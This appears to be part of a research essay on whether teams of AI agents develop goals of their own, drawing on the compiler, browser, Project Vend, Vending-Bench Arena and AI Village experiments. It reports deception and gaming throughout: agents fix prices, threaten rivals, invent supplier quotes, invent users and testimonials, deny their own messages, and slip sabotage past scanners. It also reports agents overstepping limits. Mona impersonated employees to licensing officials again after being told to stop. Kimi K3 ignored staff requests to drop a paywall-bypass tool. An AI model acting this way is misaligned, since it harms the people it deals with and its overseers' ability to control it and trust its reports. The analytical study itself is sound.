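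In early 2026, sixteen agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler in an experiment at Anthropic, which Carlini describes in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. A compiler is a program that turns source code into instructions for a processor. The work took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The finished compiler has 100,000 lines of code and can compile Linux for three types of processor. In a review that Willison quotes, Chris Lattner, who created the Swift programming language, judged it closer to "a competent textbook implementation" than to an experimental research compiler.

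The team had no orchestrator. An agent claimed a task by putting a text file named after the task in a shared folder. If two agents chose the same task, the version-control software made the second agent pick another. Agents began each session with no memory of earlier ones, so they kept notes on progress and failed approaches in the project's files.

This worked while there were hundreds of separate tests to pass, but not when the agents turned to Linux, which is one enormous job. In a case of correlated behaviour, they all worked on the same bug. Each fixed it separately, and they overwrote one another's changes.

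Carlini made it possible for each agent to work on a different bug by having GCC, an established compiler, compile a random selection of most of the Linux files and leaving the rest to the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the fault was not in the new compiler's files, and if it failed, further rounds could narrow down the faulty file. Carlini also gave some agents special roles, such as removing duplicate code or writing documentation, and added automatic checks when new features kept breaking old ones. He writes that without a nearly perfect test the agents would "solve the wrong problem", so he put most of his effort into tests and feedback.

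Cursor, which makes a coding tool, had less success with a team of equals. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin describes how the company had agents coordinate through a shared file that listed what each was doing. An agent had to lock the file before changing it. Agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and 20 of them completed about as much work as two or three. Cursor removed the locks, but the agents still avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes.

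Carlini's team shows that equal agents can sometimes work without an orchestrator. The results probably differ partly because his agents claimed separate tasks in separate files, while Cursor's all queued for one file. The projects also used different models and tests, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

Cursor's later designs gave agents different roles, but several of these also failed, as Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*. In one, a planner wrote a plan, an executor supervised workers, and a judge decided whether to continue, but every cycle had to wait for the slowest worker. Cursor then gave planning and supervision to a single executor, which went to sleep at random, did the workers' jobs itself and declared the project finished too early. Lin concluded that the executor had too many roles at once.

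In the final design, planners divide the project among subplanners and create tasks for workers, but write no code themselves. Workers do not communicate with each other and have no information about the larger project. When a worker finishes, it reports to the planner that requested the task. Hundreds of agents ran this way for about a week and built a web browser of more than a million lines of code, saving up to 1,000 changes an hour. Nobody had to intervene after the run started. Cursor did not intend the browser for outside use and expected it to have flaws.

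More checking sometimes made things worse. Cursor tried sending every change through one agent responsible for quality, and hundreds of workers had to wait for it. When the company required every change to be free of errors, agents abandoned their tasks and all tried to fix the same small mistake. Cursor dropped both rules and accepted a low, steady rate of errors. According to The Decoder, planners in a later version blocked each other with competing edits, so Cursor added shared design documents and a neutral agent to settle conflicts.

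The agents also followed poor instructions faithfully. When vaguely told to implement web standards, they worked on features that few people use. Cursor had told them to build the browser from scratch, but they used existing software libraries until the instructions for a later run listed the forbidden ones.

Lin notes that the final design resembles a human software team and suggests that this is emergent, since nobody had trained the models to work that way. But Cursor's engineers chose the roles after watching other arrangements fail, and Fortune (2026) describes a custom layer of software that keeps the agents "from descending into chaos". The resemblance is therefore weak evidence that the agents organised themselves. It may instead show which structures suit this kind of work, whether people or models do it.

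### Ten thousand agents on one problem

A larger team worked on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. A prize question about them is whether a flow that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can, when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents launched, and work on the problem used 2.7 million messages. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the cost in the millions of dollars.

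People chose the goal and changed the division of work along the way. OpenAI's staff started the project after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems. They split the agents into groups whose members could communicate, and told some groups to look for a proof that flows always stay smooth and others to look for a breakdown.

After about 50 hours, a team of nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's staff then moved agents from other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on, including to the group that succeeded. They also switched the agents to a version of the model with more training partway through the work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*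 calls the agents autonomous but says they worked under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

For the final check, GPT-6 Astra spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and completing the verification. The check did not depend on the agents agreeing with one another, so a shared mistake like those that spread through Shekkizhar's teams would not have passed.

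OpenAI does not describe any arrangement that failed or compare the group with agents that could not communicate. So we can't tell how much of the result came from the messages and how much from a stronger model, a vast number of attempts and well-timed human decisions.

### Failure, success and unassigned aims

Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that does not achieve its intended objective. If a team steadily steered towards an outcome nobody had assigned, MAST's annotators would probably label its runs "task derailment" or "disobeying the task specification". "Task derailment" also covers a run in which two AG2 agents correctly worked out that John had spent $4,500 at a market, then answered a different question about how much money he had left.

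The work on MAST did not test whether derailed runs kept reaching the same outcome despite obstacles, so the absence of emergent goals from its 14 failure modes is hardly evidence that such goals do not exist. The first reading of 150 traces is slightly stronger evidence, since the experts had no fixed list of failure modes and might have noticed something striking. But they were looking for reasons why tasks failed, in fairly short runs of weak models.

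Shekkizhar and colleagues cover a wider range of failures, with 20 failure modes that include collusion between buyers. They also judge each agent's conduct separately from the team's result. But they measure each failure against the instructions of the person an agent represents or the rules of the exchange, so they too are looking for departures from assigned aims.

The large teams show some signs of a system-level goal. Work on the compiler continued through nearly 2,000 sessions, each with a new agent. Linux needs a small piece of code to start on some processors. The compiler's version was too big, so the agents switched to GCC for that piece, which Carlini calls cheating. In one of Cursor's runs, the agents badly broke the browser while restructuring it, then got it closer to working again within days. Cursor's workers did not know about the larger project, so the goal "build a browser"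 explains the pattern of their work better than their separate tasks do.

But people had assigned all of these goals and built the tests that kept the agents on course. The replacement agents also had the same model and prompt, so their persistence is weak evidence that the goals belonged to the system. The teams did not always behave like one agent, either. One team fixed the same Linux bug 16 times and overwrote the result, which a single programmer would not do. It would be more revealing to withdraw the goal halfway, for instance by telling the planners to stop work on the browser, and see whether the team kept returning to it, but none of the three accounts includes such a test.

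The failed runs are mostly evidence of miscoordination, with some evidence of contagion. The agents that got stuck on Linux are also an example of correlated behaviour. The work of the compiler, browser and Navier–Stokes teams supports the explanation that agents carried out a goal they were assigned.

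## Shops run by AI: Project Vend and Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI systems for safety, has run agents in real and simulated shops. The agents have to keep trading for months, whereas the job of building a compiler ends when the compiler passes or fails its tests. They deal with customers who bargain and suppliers who may cheat, and their main score is the money in the account. This makes a shop a good place to look for a motive that goes beyond the instructions.

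### One shopkeeper

In 2025 Andon Labs and Anthropic put Claudius, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7, in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. According to its instructions, quoted in *Project Vend*, Anthropic's report on the first phase, Claudius owned a vending machine, had to "generate profits from it", and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It chose the stock, set prices, answered customers on the messaging service Slack, and asked Andon Labs staff to do the physical work.

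Claudius lost money. Employees talked it into giving them discount codes and free items, and it quoted prices for tungsten cubes without checking what the cubes cost. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. Another asked why it gave Anthropic staff 25% off when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius replied that this was an excellent point and said it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

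Claudius also became confused about what it was. On 31 March 2025 it described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, then claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons. The next morning it promised to deliver goods itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected, it sent several emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, in which someone explained the episode as an April Fool's joke, and it resumed selling snacks. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

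The generosity, at least, also appeared outside Anthropic's office. Andon Labs had agents running seven real vending machines, and its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) found that they regularly put pleasing customers above profit. None made a meaningful profit, although staff often stepped in to help.

### A chief executive and a merchandise agent

In a December follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase, which moved Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) and opened machines in New York and London. It also added two agents to work with Claudius. Seymour Cash, the chief executive, set targets such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel for agents. Clothius designed and ordered custom goods such as T-shirts and stress balls.

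The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* describes Anthropic's diagram of the system, in which Cash is at the top and exchanges messages with Claudius, Clothius and the human staff. Claudius could look up products and suppliers on the web but could not pay, so it had to check with a person before buying anything.

Under Cash's rules, every financial decision needed its approval and every price had to leave a margin of at least 50%. In one message, Cash congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, 208% of the target, and ended with "Build the empire." Cash also reported the quarter's revenue so far as $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000, but miscalculated the difference by $63.55.

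In practice, Cash was lenient. It approved about eight of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently for every one it denied. It denied more than 100, so it approved more than 800. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and free items by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A refund or credit costs the shop the full price of an item, while a discount costs only part of it. Anthropic suspects that the business started to make money despite having Cash as its chief executive.

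The shop did make money, though, with steady weekly profits from October 2025, according to The Decoder. Stress balls, the most popular custom product, had a margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50%. Some tungsten cubes became profitable once Andon Labs bought a laser engraver to do the lettering itself.

Anthropic attributes most of the improvement to procedures and tools. Claudius now had to use its research tools to check prices and delivery dates before quoting them. Prices went up and waits got longer, but the quotes were realistic. The inventory system always showed what each item had cost. Clothius also helped, probably because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, so Claudius could concentrate on food and drink.

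Pressure from Cash, Claudius's supervisor, did little good and may have done harm. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so its second opinion was worth little. When an engineer asked for a contract that fixed the price of onions to be bought in January, Cash called the idea brilliant and drafted terms for 400 pounds. Neither agent noticed the problem until a member of staff told them that the United States has banned onion futures since 1958.

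Anthropic ranked these causes by judgement, not measurement. It changed the models, prompts, tools and team over the same months, and had no comparable shop without Cash. Its employees had also begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals. When Anthropic gave the system to Wall Street Journal reporters, they found creative ways to get free goods, so the shop's better results may be partly due to customers who pushed less hard.

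### Nights of "eternal transcendence"

Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Cash and Claudius had been messaging each other all night. In one exchange, Cash wrote "ETERNAL TRANSCENDENCE INFINITE COMPLETE" and reported going from nothing to $527 in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius called this the absolute pinnacle of achievement, repeated Cash's phrase and added a list of "ultimate completion metrics".

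Anthropic compares these conversations to a "spiritual bliss attractor state" it had already described in its Claude 4 models. The two agents seem to have started with the same tendency, and each reply then prompted a grander one. This is correlated behaviour made worse by contagion, and also goal drift, since the channel was meant for discussing business. It does not look like a new goal, because firmer prompts eventually stopped it and Anthropic reports no sign that the agents looked for another way to continue.

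### Where the profit motive was

The models were instructed to make a profit from the start, and in phase two the procedures also encouraged it. But the models tended to make decisions that worked against profit. Anthropic suspects that their training to be helpful made them decide like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

The most persistent tendency on record is generosity. When Cash's rules made discounts harder to give, refunds and store credits went up. Two agents with the same training could each have been inclined to say yes to an unhappy customer, and growing sales would bring more refunds anyway. That explanation is simpler than a group changing its means when something blocks it, though the pattern looks like that too. Replacing Cash with a differently trained model would have been a useful test. If the generosity had continued, the cause would more likely have been how the agents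 divided the work, or Claudius alone.

The chain of command was as weak as the profit motive. During a staff vote on the chief executive's name, an employee convinced Claudius, without any evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg". The employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague. Claudius announced that Mihir had become the actual chief executive, and the project's overseers had to give the post back to Cash.

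Nobody removed the profit instruction to test whether the agents would still seek profit. It would be surprising if they did, since they had trouble seeking profit even with the instruction. The profit goal in Project Vend came from the prompts and procedures that people wrote. The models themselves contributed a tendency to please people.

### A shop and a café

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run. Its co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the vending machine now ran so well that it was a bit boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026), a summary of the interview, describes each business as having a lead agent, which acts as a "mechanical CEO", and subagents for procurement, customer messages and logistics. At Andon Market, a shop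 in San Francisco, an agent called Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers.

An agent called Mona manages a café in Stockholm. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Mona runs on Google's Gemini and handles hiring, stock and operations, while human baristas make the coffee. Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that the first week's orders included 120 eggs, although the café has no stove. Mona suggested cooking the eggs in the high-speed oven, but the staff pointed out that they would probably explode.

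PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* describes a more serious lapse. Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

That is persistence of a kind, but by a single agent. The accounts of both businesses treat Luna and Mona as single characters and report no exchanges between a lead agent and its subagents. They illustrate what one agent can do with a business, but provide almost no evidence on whether a group of agents had an aim of its own.

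### Rival machines in one place

Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by Andon Labs, gives a model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending machine, and scores it by its final bank balance. In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, the agents can email one another, trade goods and send money. They know that their rivals are AIs, but human pseudonyms hide which model runs which machine. An agent can also report a rival to management.

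The prompts put strong pressure on the agents to win. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Manthorpe (2026) reports that the prompt included an instruction to do "whatever it takes to maximise your bank balance". According to the profile *Andon Labs*, the prompt in the Arena test of Claude Mythos Preview included a threat to shut down underperforming agents.

In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 competed against the older Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. According to Claude World, it recruited all three into a price cartel. Futurism reports that the cartel price for a bottle of water was $3 and that the agent wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Manthorpe describes Opus 4.6 raising its own price for Kit Kats by 75% when GPT-5.2, a fellow cartel member, ran short of them.

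Opus 4.6 also misled suppliers. It told one that it bought exclusively from them, at more than 500 units a month, while it was also buying elsewhere. According to Claude World, this got it a 40% price cut. It also cited lower quotes from other distributors, and Inc. reports that Andon Labs found these quotes were entirely invented.

Three later rounds had different line-ups.

| Round | Models | Result | Price agreements |
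|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 lost to both others | Opus 4.8 joined cartels and threatened members that cut prices |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Fable 5 came last | Fable 5 started every cartel, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 | About $7,400, $7,000 and $3,200 | Sol proposed a price floor and then undercut it |

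Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Opus 4.8's reasoning before it joined a cartel. The agent considered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules did not forbid coordinating prices, and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%. Later it wrote that "the collusion held perfectly". When another seller cut its prices, Opus 4.8 warned that the seller "would bleed out first in a race to the bottom" and asked it to restore them.

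Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in the June round, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In one run, it wrote that price-fixing was "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", then considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization". NeuronFeed reports another case in which it refused in writing to join a cartel while privately planning to match its rivals' prices.

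Five Arena runs are a small sample, so Andon Labs also cites results from its other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally prone to forming cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, but this explains only part of the difference, because a larger share of its emails were about coordination.

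Price agreements did not guarantee success. Fable 5 started all the cartels in its round and finished behind GPT-5.5, which joined none. Arena customers nearly always choose the cheapest option, so a seller outside a cartel can take the cartel's customers by charging less.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces in the July round, while Sol broke two and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, broke one. It also says Opus 5 reached a record balance of $11,182 while competing, but TechFeed shows that this figure comes from the version without rivals.

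### What the training did

Anderson reports that Anthropic attributed its models' conduct to training in business tasks and training to withstand other agents that try to exploit the model. He writes that the behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left out both for Opus 4.8.

Andon Labs found no lying or power-seeking in its tests of Opus 4.8, but price-fixing had only become less frequent. As a downside of its better behavior, Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 and accepted much worse deals. When it turned down a cartel, it tended to do so to avoid punishment in the simulation, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains.

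Some of the deception then returned within two weeks with Fable 5, and Opus 5 was inventing supplier bids again in July. These models may have received similar training, or more capable models may find such tactics on their own. Successive Claude models differ in many ways at once, so comparing two versions of one model that differed only in the business training would help separate these explanations.

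Either way, the evidence suggests that the cartels came from individual models rather than from the group. In the five June runs, all three models had the same market and means of communication, yet one always proposed the cartels, one accepted and one refused. Behavior in the Arena therefore depended on the model, whereas the results of the simulated pollution votes depended on the voting rule.

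The agents often know that they are in a simulation, which may explain some of the misconduct. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were not real. Models that deceive in a simulation may not deceive people in real work. However, Mona, an agent that runs on a different company's model, did deceive real officials by email.

### Does a cartel have a goal?

A cartel's high price is the best candidate so far for a goal that belongs to a group. Nobody told the agents to fix prices, but several of them aim for the same high price, and when one departs from it, another tries to bring it back. Someone who saw only the prices might well conclude that one owner ran all the machines.

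But separate profit-seekers behave differently from a single owner when cheating is profitable. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch, reports that the agents in the July agreement all bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

Suppose customers buy 300 bottles a day (an invented number) and always choose the cheapest. If the three agents all charge $2.15 and share the customers equally, each sells 100 bottles at a profit of 65 cents and makes $65. If one of them charges $2.14, it sells all 300 at a profit of 64 cents and makes $192, while the others make nothing. For an owner of all three machines, that cut would lower total profit from $195 to $192. Sol's cut therefore makes sense for a seller that wants profit for itself rather than for the group.

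Separate profit goals can also explain the cartels that held. If undercutting starts a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, an agent that cheats makes $192 once, while three days of keeping the agreement bring in $195. An agent with most of a year left therefore earns more by keeping the agreement, and threats like those of Opus 4.8 make this clearer to the others. So the agent that polices the cartel is protecting its own income. The shutdown threat works against such agreements, because an agent that has to outrank its rivals gains something from their losses.

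Sellers can reach high prices without an agreement. Language Log's *More on algorithmic culture* quotes a proof about two sellers that set prices by algorithm. The first uses any "no-regret" method, which in the long run earns at least as much as the best fixed price would have. If the second sets prices that do reasonably well against that method, prices end up near monopoly level, even if the second never reacts to the first and so cannot threaten it. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) quotes the economist Mallesh Pai on the difficulty this creates for regulators, who usually look for a threat or an agreement. Language models can apparently do something similar, since agents in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) matched prices to the penny without a private channel.

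This result weakens the case for a group goal, because it shows that two sellers, each acting in its own interest, can produce the price a single owner would choose. A group goal and separate self-interest both predict shared high prices, so those prices aren't evidence for one explanation over the other.

Other observations could help distinguish a group with its own goal from separate profit-seekers. As the last day of the simulated year approaches, a price war can do less damage, so separate profit-seekers should start to break the price agreement, while a group with its own goal should keep to it. A group that wanted joint profit would also let the machine with the cheapest supplies do most of the selling, even if the other members earned less and got nothing in return. Andon Labs' reports on Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 describe agents that raised prices together, but no agent that gave up its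 own profit to increase the cartel's.

The agents therefore used price agreements, which nobody had assigned, to pursue the profits they had been assigned to make. The cartel served several separate profit goals at once. Project Vend and the Arena both support the explanation that agents carried out assigned goals, clumsily in Project Vend and ruthlessly in the Arena. Project Vend also shows correlated behaviour, since Cash and Claudius shared blind spots, and some contagion in their overnight conversations.

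## The AI Village: agents sharing a world for months

The AI Village is a public experiment that began in April 2025. Its agents can do almost anything a person can do with a computer, and their task usually changes every few weeks, whereas the agents in Project Vend had one small business to run. The organisers, a charity called AI Digest, mostly leave the Village's agents alone. The Village is therefore a good place to check whether groups of agents tend to develop aims of their own.

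### A computer, a memory and a group chat

According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, each agent has an email account, access to a group chat and its own Linux computer with internet access. The organisers set a goal, such as raising money for charity or holding a chess tournament, by posting it in the chat and adding a reminder to every agent's prompt.

The Village almost always has only one instance of each model, and that instance keeps its memory from one goal to the next. Months of events do not fit into a model's context, so after every 40 actions the software prompts the agent to write down what it wants to remember. The agent then starts a new session with its notes and the latest events. When the notes get too long, it has to shorten them. Kozobarich's outside account, *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, quotes Claude Opus 4.5 as saying,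 "My memory preserves the conclusions and discards the generative middle." As a result, an agent can treat one of its own guesses as a fact weeks later.

The Village started with four agents running two hours a day. It had about ten agents at the end of 2025 and 27 in August 2026, by then running eight hours a day. Viewers could post in the chat until the organisers stopped this in the summer of 2025. By mid-2026 the organisers sent only one to four steering messages in a typical week. When agents strayed far from a goal, the organisers sometimes stepped in and sometimes waited to see how far the agents would go.

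### A mailing list that never existed

In May 2025, the organisers asked the agents to write a story and celebrate it in person with 100 people. During the planning, OpenAI's model o3 referred to a list of 93 contacts that did not exist. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up the list, and Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. All four agents then spent four days searching for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that there was no such list. Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* reports that they lost more than eight hours, about all the time they had in those four days. The event still took place in a San Francisco park, with 23 people.

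Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* suggests how the list arose. When o3 lacked real data, it often made up something plausible, and it probably forgot that the data was invented when it compressed its memory. The other agents, from three companies in all, did not have this habit but got their belief in the list from o3, which makes this a case of contagion. The false belief and the assigned goal of inviting guests are enough to explain why the group kept searching despite obstacles, though a group with its own goal might do the same.

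In an episode from that autumn, it is harder to tell whether the agents picked up a behaviour from one another or were all disposed to it already. The organisers had asked the agents to reduce global poverty, and the Claude agents promoted a website that checked whether people qualified for benefits. Only one charity, Heifer International, answered their emails, and it turned them down twice. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that Heifer had declined but had "validated" the tool. The claim became more exaggerated in later emails, until Claude Opus 4.1 wrote that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Opus's notes contained both the false claim and a correct record of the rejection.

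The next goal provides a useful comparison. The same agents now promoted a puzzle game, and no colleague had given them a false report to start from. They still invented users and testimonials. So contagion explains why several agents told the same story about Heifer, but the tendency to exaggerate was probably in the models already. (The agents tried to send about 300 emails in the two campaigns. They had invented most of the addresses, so only a few dozen arrived.)

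### Voting out an innocent agent

In March 2026, the organisers had twelve agents build a role-playing game together and gave some of them a reason to deceive the rest. According to *Can Agents Fool Each Other?*, each agent secretly rolled a die at the start of the day, and any that rolled a one became a saboteur and had to slip a reference to an egg into the game. The others could call up to four meetings a day and vote out anyone they suspected.

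Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 got an egg past the others, each on its second attempt. The agents had written programs that scanned new code for words related to eggs, and they added words when a saboteur found a missing one. Opus 4.6 got around the scanners by drawing an egg as a shape. The defenders changed their methods when one failed, which is one sign of a system-level goal, but the rules had assigned them the goal of keeping eggs out.

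Agreement among the agents was weak evidence that they were right. DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced that GPT-5 was a saboteur. According to Kozobarich, it assigned the letters E and G to the irregular spacing in GPT-5's code and read the result, EGGEEEGEEGGEEG, as a possible hidden message. The agents voted unanimously against GPT-5, which was never a saboteur. Another time, Sonnet 4.5 announced in the chat that it was the saboteur and then denied having said so. Opus 4.6 produced the logs, but Sonnet 4.5's denial was so confident that other agents began to doubt the logs, and the agent that had spotted the confession apologised for spreading unverified information.

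Refusals may have spread too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to play the saboteur because the other agents might vote it out, which would stop it working on the game. Sonnet 4.5 refused the next day, though both later accepted the role without hesitation. Sonnet 4.5 may have picked up the refusal from Sonnet 4.6, or the two closely related models may have resolved a conflict between two assigned goals in the same way.

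### Help for rivals and a project nobody assigned

An agent that gives something up for a shared outcome is better evidence of a group aim than one that shares a belief. The Village seemed to produce such a case in the summer of 2025, when four agents each opened an online shop and competed to make the most profit. AI Digest's *Create your own merch store* reports that they kept sharing technical fixes with their rivals. (A Claude model writes these timeline summaries, and each one warns that it may contain errors.) But the agents did not always help each other. After Claude Opus 4 advertised a 38.5% discount, o3 tested Claude's checkout and published an article saying that the discount did not exist.

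Sharing a fix takes an agent very little effort, and developers train these models to be helpful, so the help is weak evidence of a common aim. Sharing can also benefit each agent separately, as a contest to complete the most computer games showed. Agents announced which games they were beating, and others copied them and scored more than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared messages, each agent stuck with the first game it found. This is one of the few cases in which the organisers removed communication to see what changed. Later groups have been less consistent, sometimes agreeing to work together and sometimes competing.

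In January 2026, the organisers told the agents to elect a leader, who would choose the week's goal. GPT-5 prepared a ballot form that never went online. AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!* recounts that the agents voted in the chat instead. Three candidates tied with nine approvals each, and DeepSeek-V3.2 won the runoff by seven votes to one and chose an interactive story as the goal. The first two rounds of repairs to the story fixed one fault and introduced another, and the third left development files in the package, so the team needed a fourth.

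During the election, the GPT agents split off to run an infrastructure team for it. Their work still served the assigned goal to some extent, because the infrastructure was for the election, even though the split looks like a subgroup choosing its own goal. OpenAI's models had also behaved this way individually. Tekofsky describes o3 and GPT-5 neglecting goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets, so a shared disposition is a likely explanation for the split. It would be less likely if agents from other companies had joined the team, or if the team had kept going after the election.

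A better candidate for an unassigned group goal dates from August 2025, when the agents had a few days to do as they pleased. According to Kozobarich, Opus 4 suggested an artwork visible from space, and Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed a scavenger hunt instead. Within five minutes the agents had praised the idea and expanded it into the "Global Data Mosaic". The plan, which nobody had requested and no single agent had designed, included time capsules around the world, environmental sensors and activities in 24 time zones.

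The Mosaic project does not seem to have lasted. AI Digest records that the agents spent two days unable to share a working form and then got a new goal, the games contest. AI Digest's summary of that week does not mention the Mosaic. Every agent was openly working on the project while it ran, so their separate aims predicted their behaviour as well as a group aim would have. Each addition to the plan made sense given the last one, but together the additions made the project impossible.

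### Drift over long periods

Agents that run for months have more time to depart from their instructions. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). It compared agents' baseline behavior with their behavior when the environment offered competing goals, or after they had pursued another goal as a means to an end. All the models drifted more when they had to adapt over a long time and were under pressure to change course, seemingly in part because they increasingly repeated patterns in the text as it grew longer.

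Newer models resist this pressure better but can pick up drift from other agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents had to maximise the profits of an imaginary hedge fund. Recent models kept to that goal under pressure, but they often drifted when they had to continue from the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted. This matters in a shared world because capable new agents read what weaker ones have written.

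An agent in the Village also inherits a shortened version of its own record. *More capable AI, less money raised* (2026) traces one belief of Gemini 3.1 Pro to its notes. The agent had noted that it should avoid some online discussions because the agents there were only repeating themselves. When it compressed its memory, this sensible note became a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

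Gemini 2.5 Pro drifted further. *Saving Gemini* recounts that over more than 1,400 hours Gemini had repeated trouble with its computer, much of it caused by its own misclicks. By 2026 it was writing a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that offered what it called proof of an intelligent adversary. In June the organisers made helping Gemini the whole Village's goal. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) reports that the other agents persuaded it to run network tests, and that it retracted the theory the same afternoon. So agents can correct each other's false beliefs as well as spread them.

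Neither Gemini's theory nor the spreadsheets became a goal of the group. DeepSeek-V3.2 came closer to getting the group to share its aims, since the organisers describe it as trying to bring other agents into its schemes instead of working on the assigned goal. It did not always succeed, and Sonnet 4.6, for instance, refused to go along when DeepSeek pressed one of its invented performance measures on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

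### Four months of separate goals

Between 6 July and 6 November 2026, the organisers ran a different kind of test, in which they made private projects the assignment. AI Digest reports that 22 agents each started with a different goal, and that most newcomers were given their own or chose one. Claude Opus 5 disproved about 480 mathematical conjectures, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote thousands of chapters of fiction.

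The agents had no common task, but they developed a practice of checking one another's results by downloading the files and rerunning the programs. Each new agent adopted the practice. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 claimed to have posted seven technical comments on outside projects, but Claude Opus 4.8 looked for them and found none. DeepSeek then lowered the score it had given itself from about 98 to about 30.

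This checking is the closest thing in the Village to a group aim. It took time from the checkers' own projects, and it continued as members came and went. But Opus 4.8's assigned goal was to help all the others reach theirs. DeepSeek's goal was to have good relationships with outside agents, which it could pursue without accurate scores. Several recent models may also have learned in training to verify results.

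An incident in late October helps to show whether the agents were steering towards correct results or repeating a routine. Four of them ran the program behind one of Opus 5's results and found nothing wrong, but two others read the code and found two defects. A group set on accuracy would have had reason to read the code from the start. Opus 5 then relabelled the repeated runs as checks that a program gives the same answer twice, so the group could adapt its practice to some extent.

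In much of their other activity, the agents failed to adapt. Gemini 3.8 Flash sealed entries in a ledger that grew past 54,000 "jobs". By November many agents were posting status notes in fixed loops, and when staff told one to stop repeating itself, it began repeating something else. Staff asked Kimi K3 several times to delete a tool for getting past paywalls and to stop using it, and got no visible reply. In these cases individual agents failed to drop an activity, and AI Digest doesn't describe any others joining in.

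AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes how one of the agents analyzed 17 months of the group's logs. The agent found that 1,574 automatic reminders had no lasting effect, but a single change to the standing prompt raised the use of one kind of comment in commands from 0% to 78% within three days. It also reported that agents imitated their peers, then withdrew the finding when the effect disappeared after controlling for stable differences. The agent was studying its own group, and comments in commands are a minor habit. Still, the study suggests that the prompt can shape what these agents do more than messages can, and that some apparent imitation has another cause.

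The next goal, a census of AI agents active on the internet, led to a clear chain of command. In its notes from 24 November, Fable 5.1 listed work that had to wait for a coordinating agent's decision and added, "Nobody repairs anything until she rules." Such a hierarchy could make a group behave more like one agent, but this one served a project the agents had been assigned.

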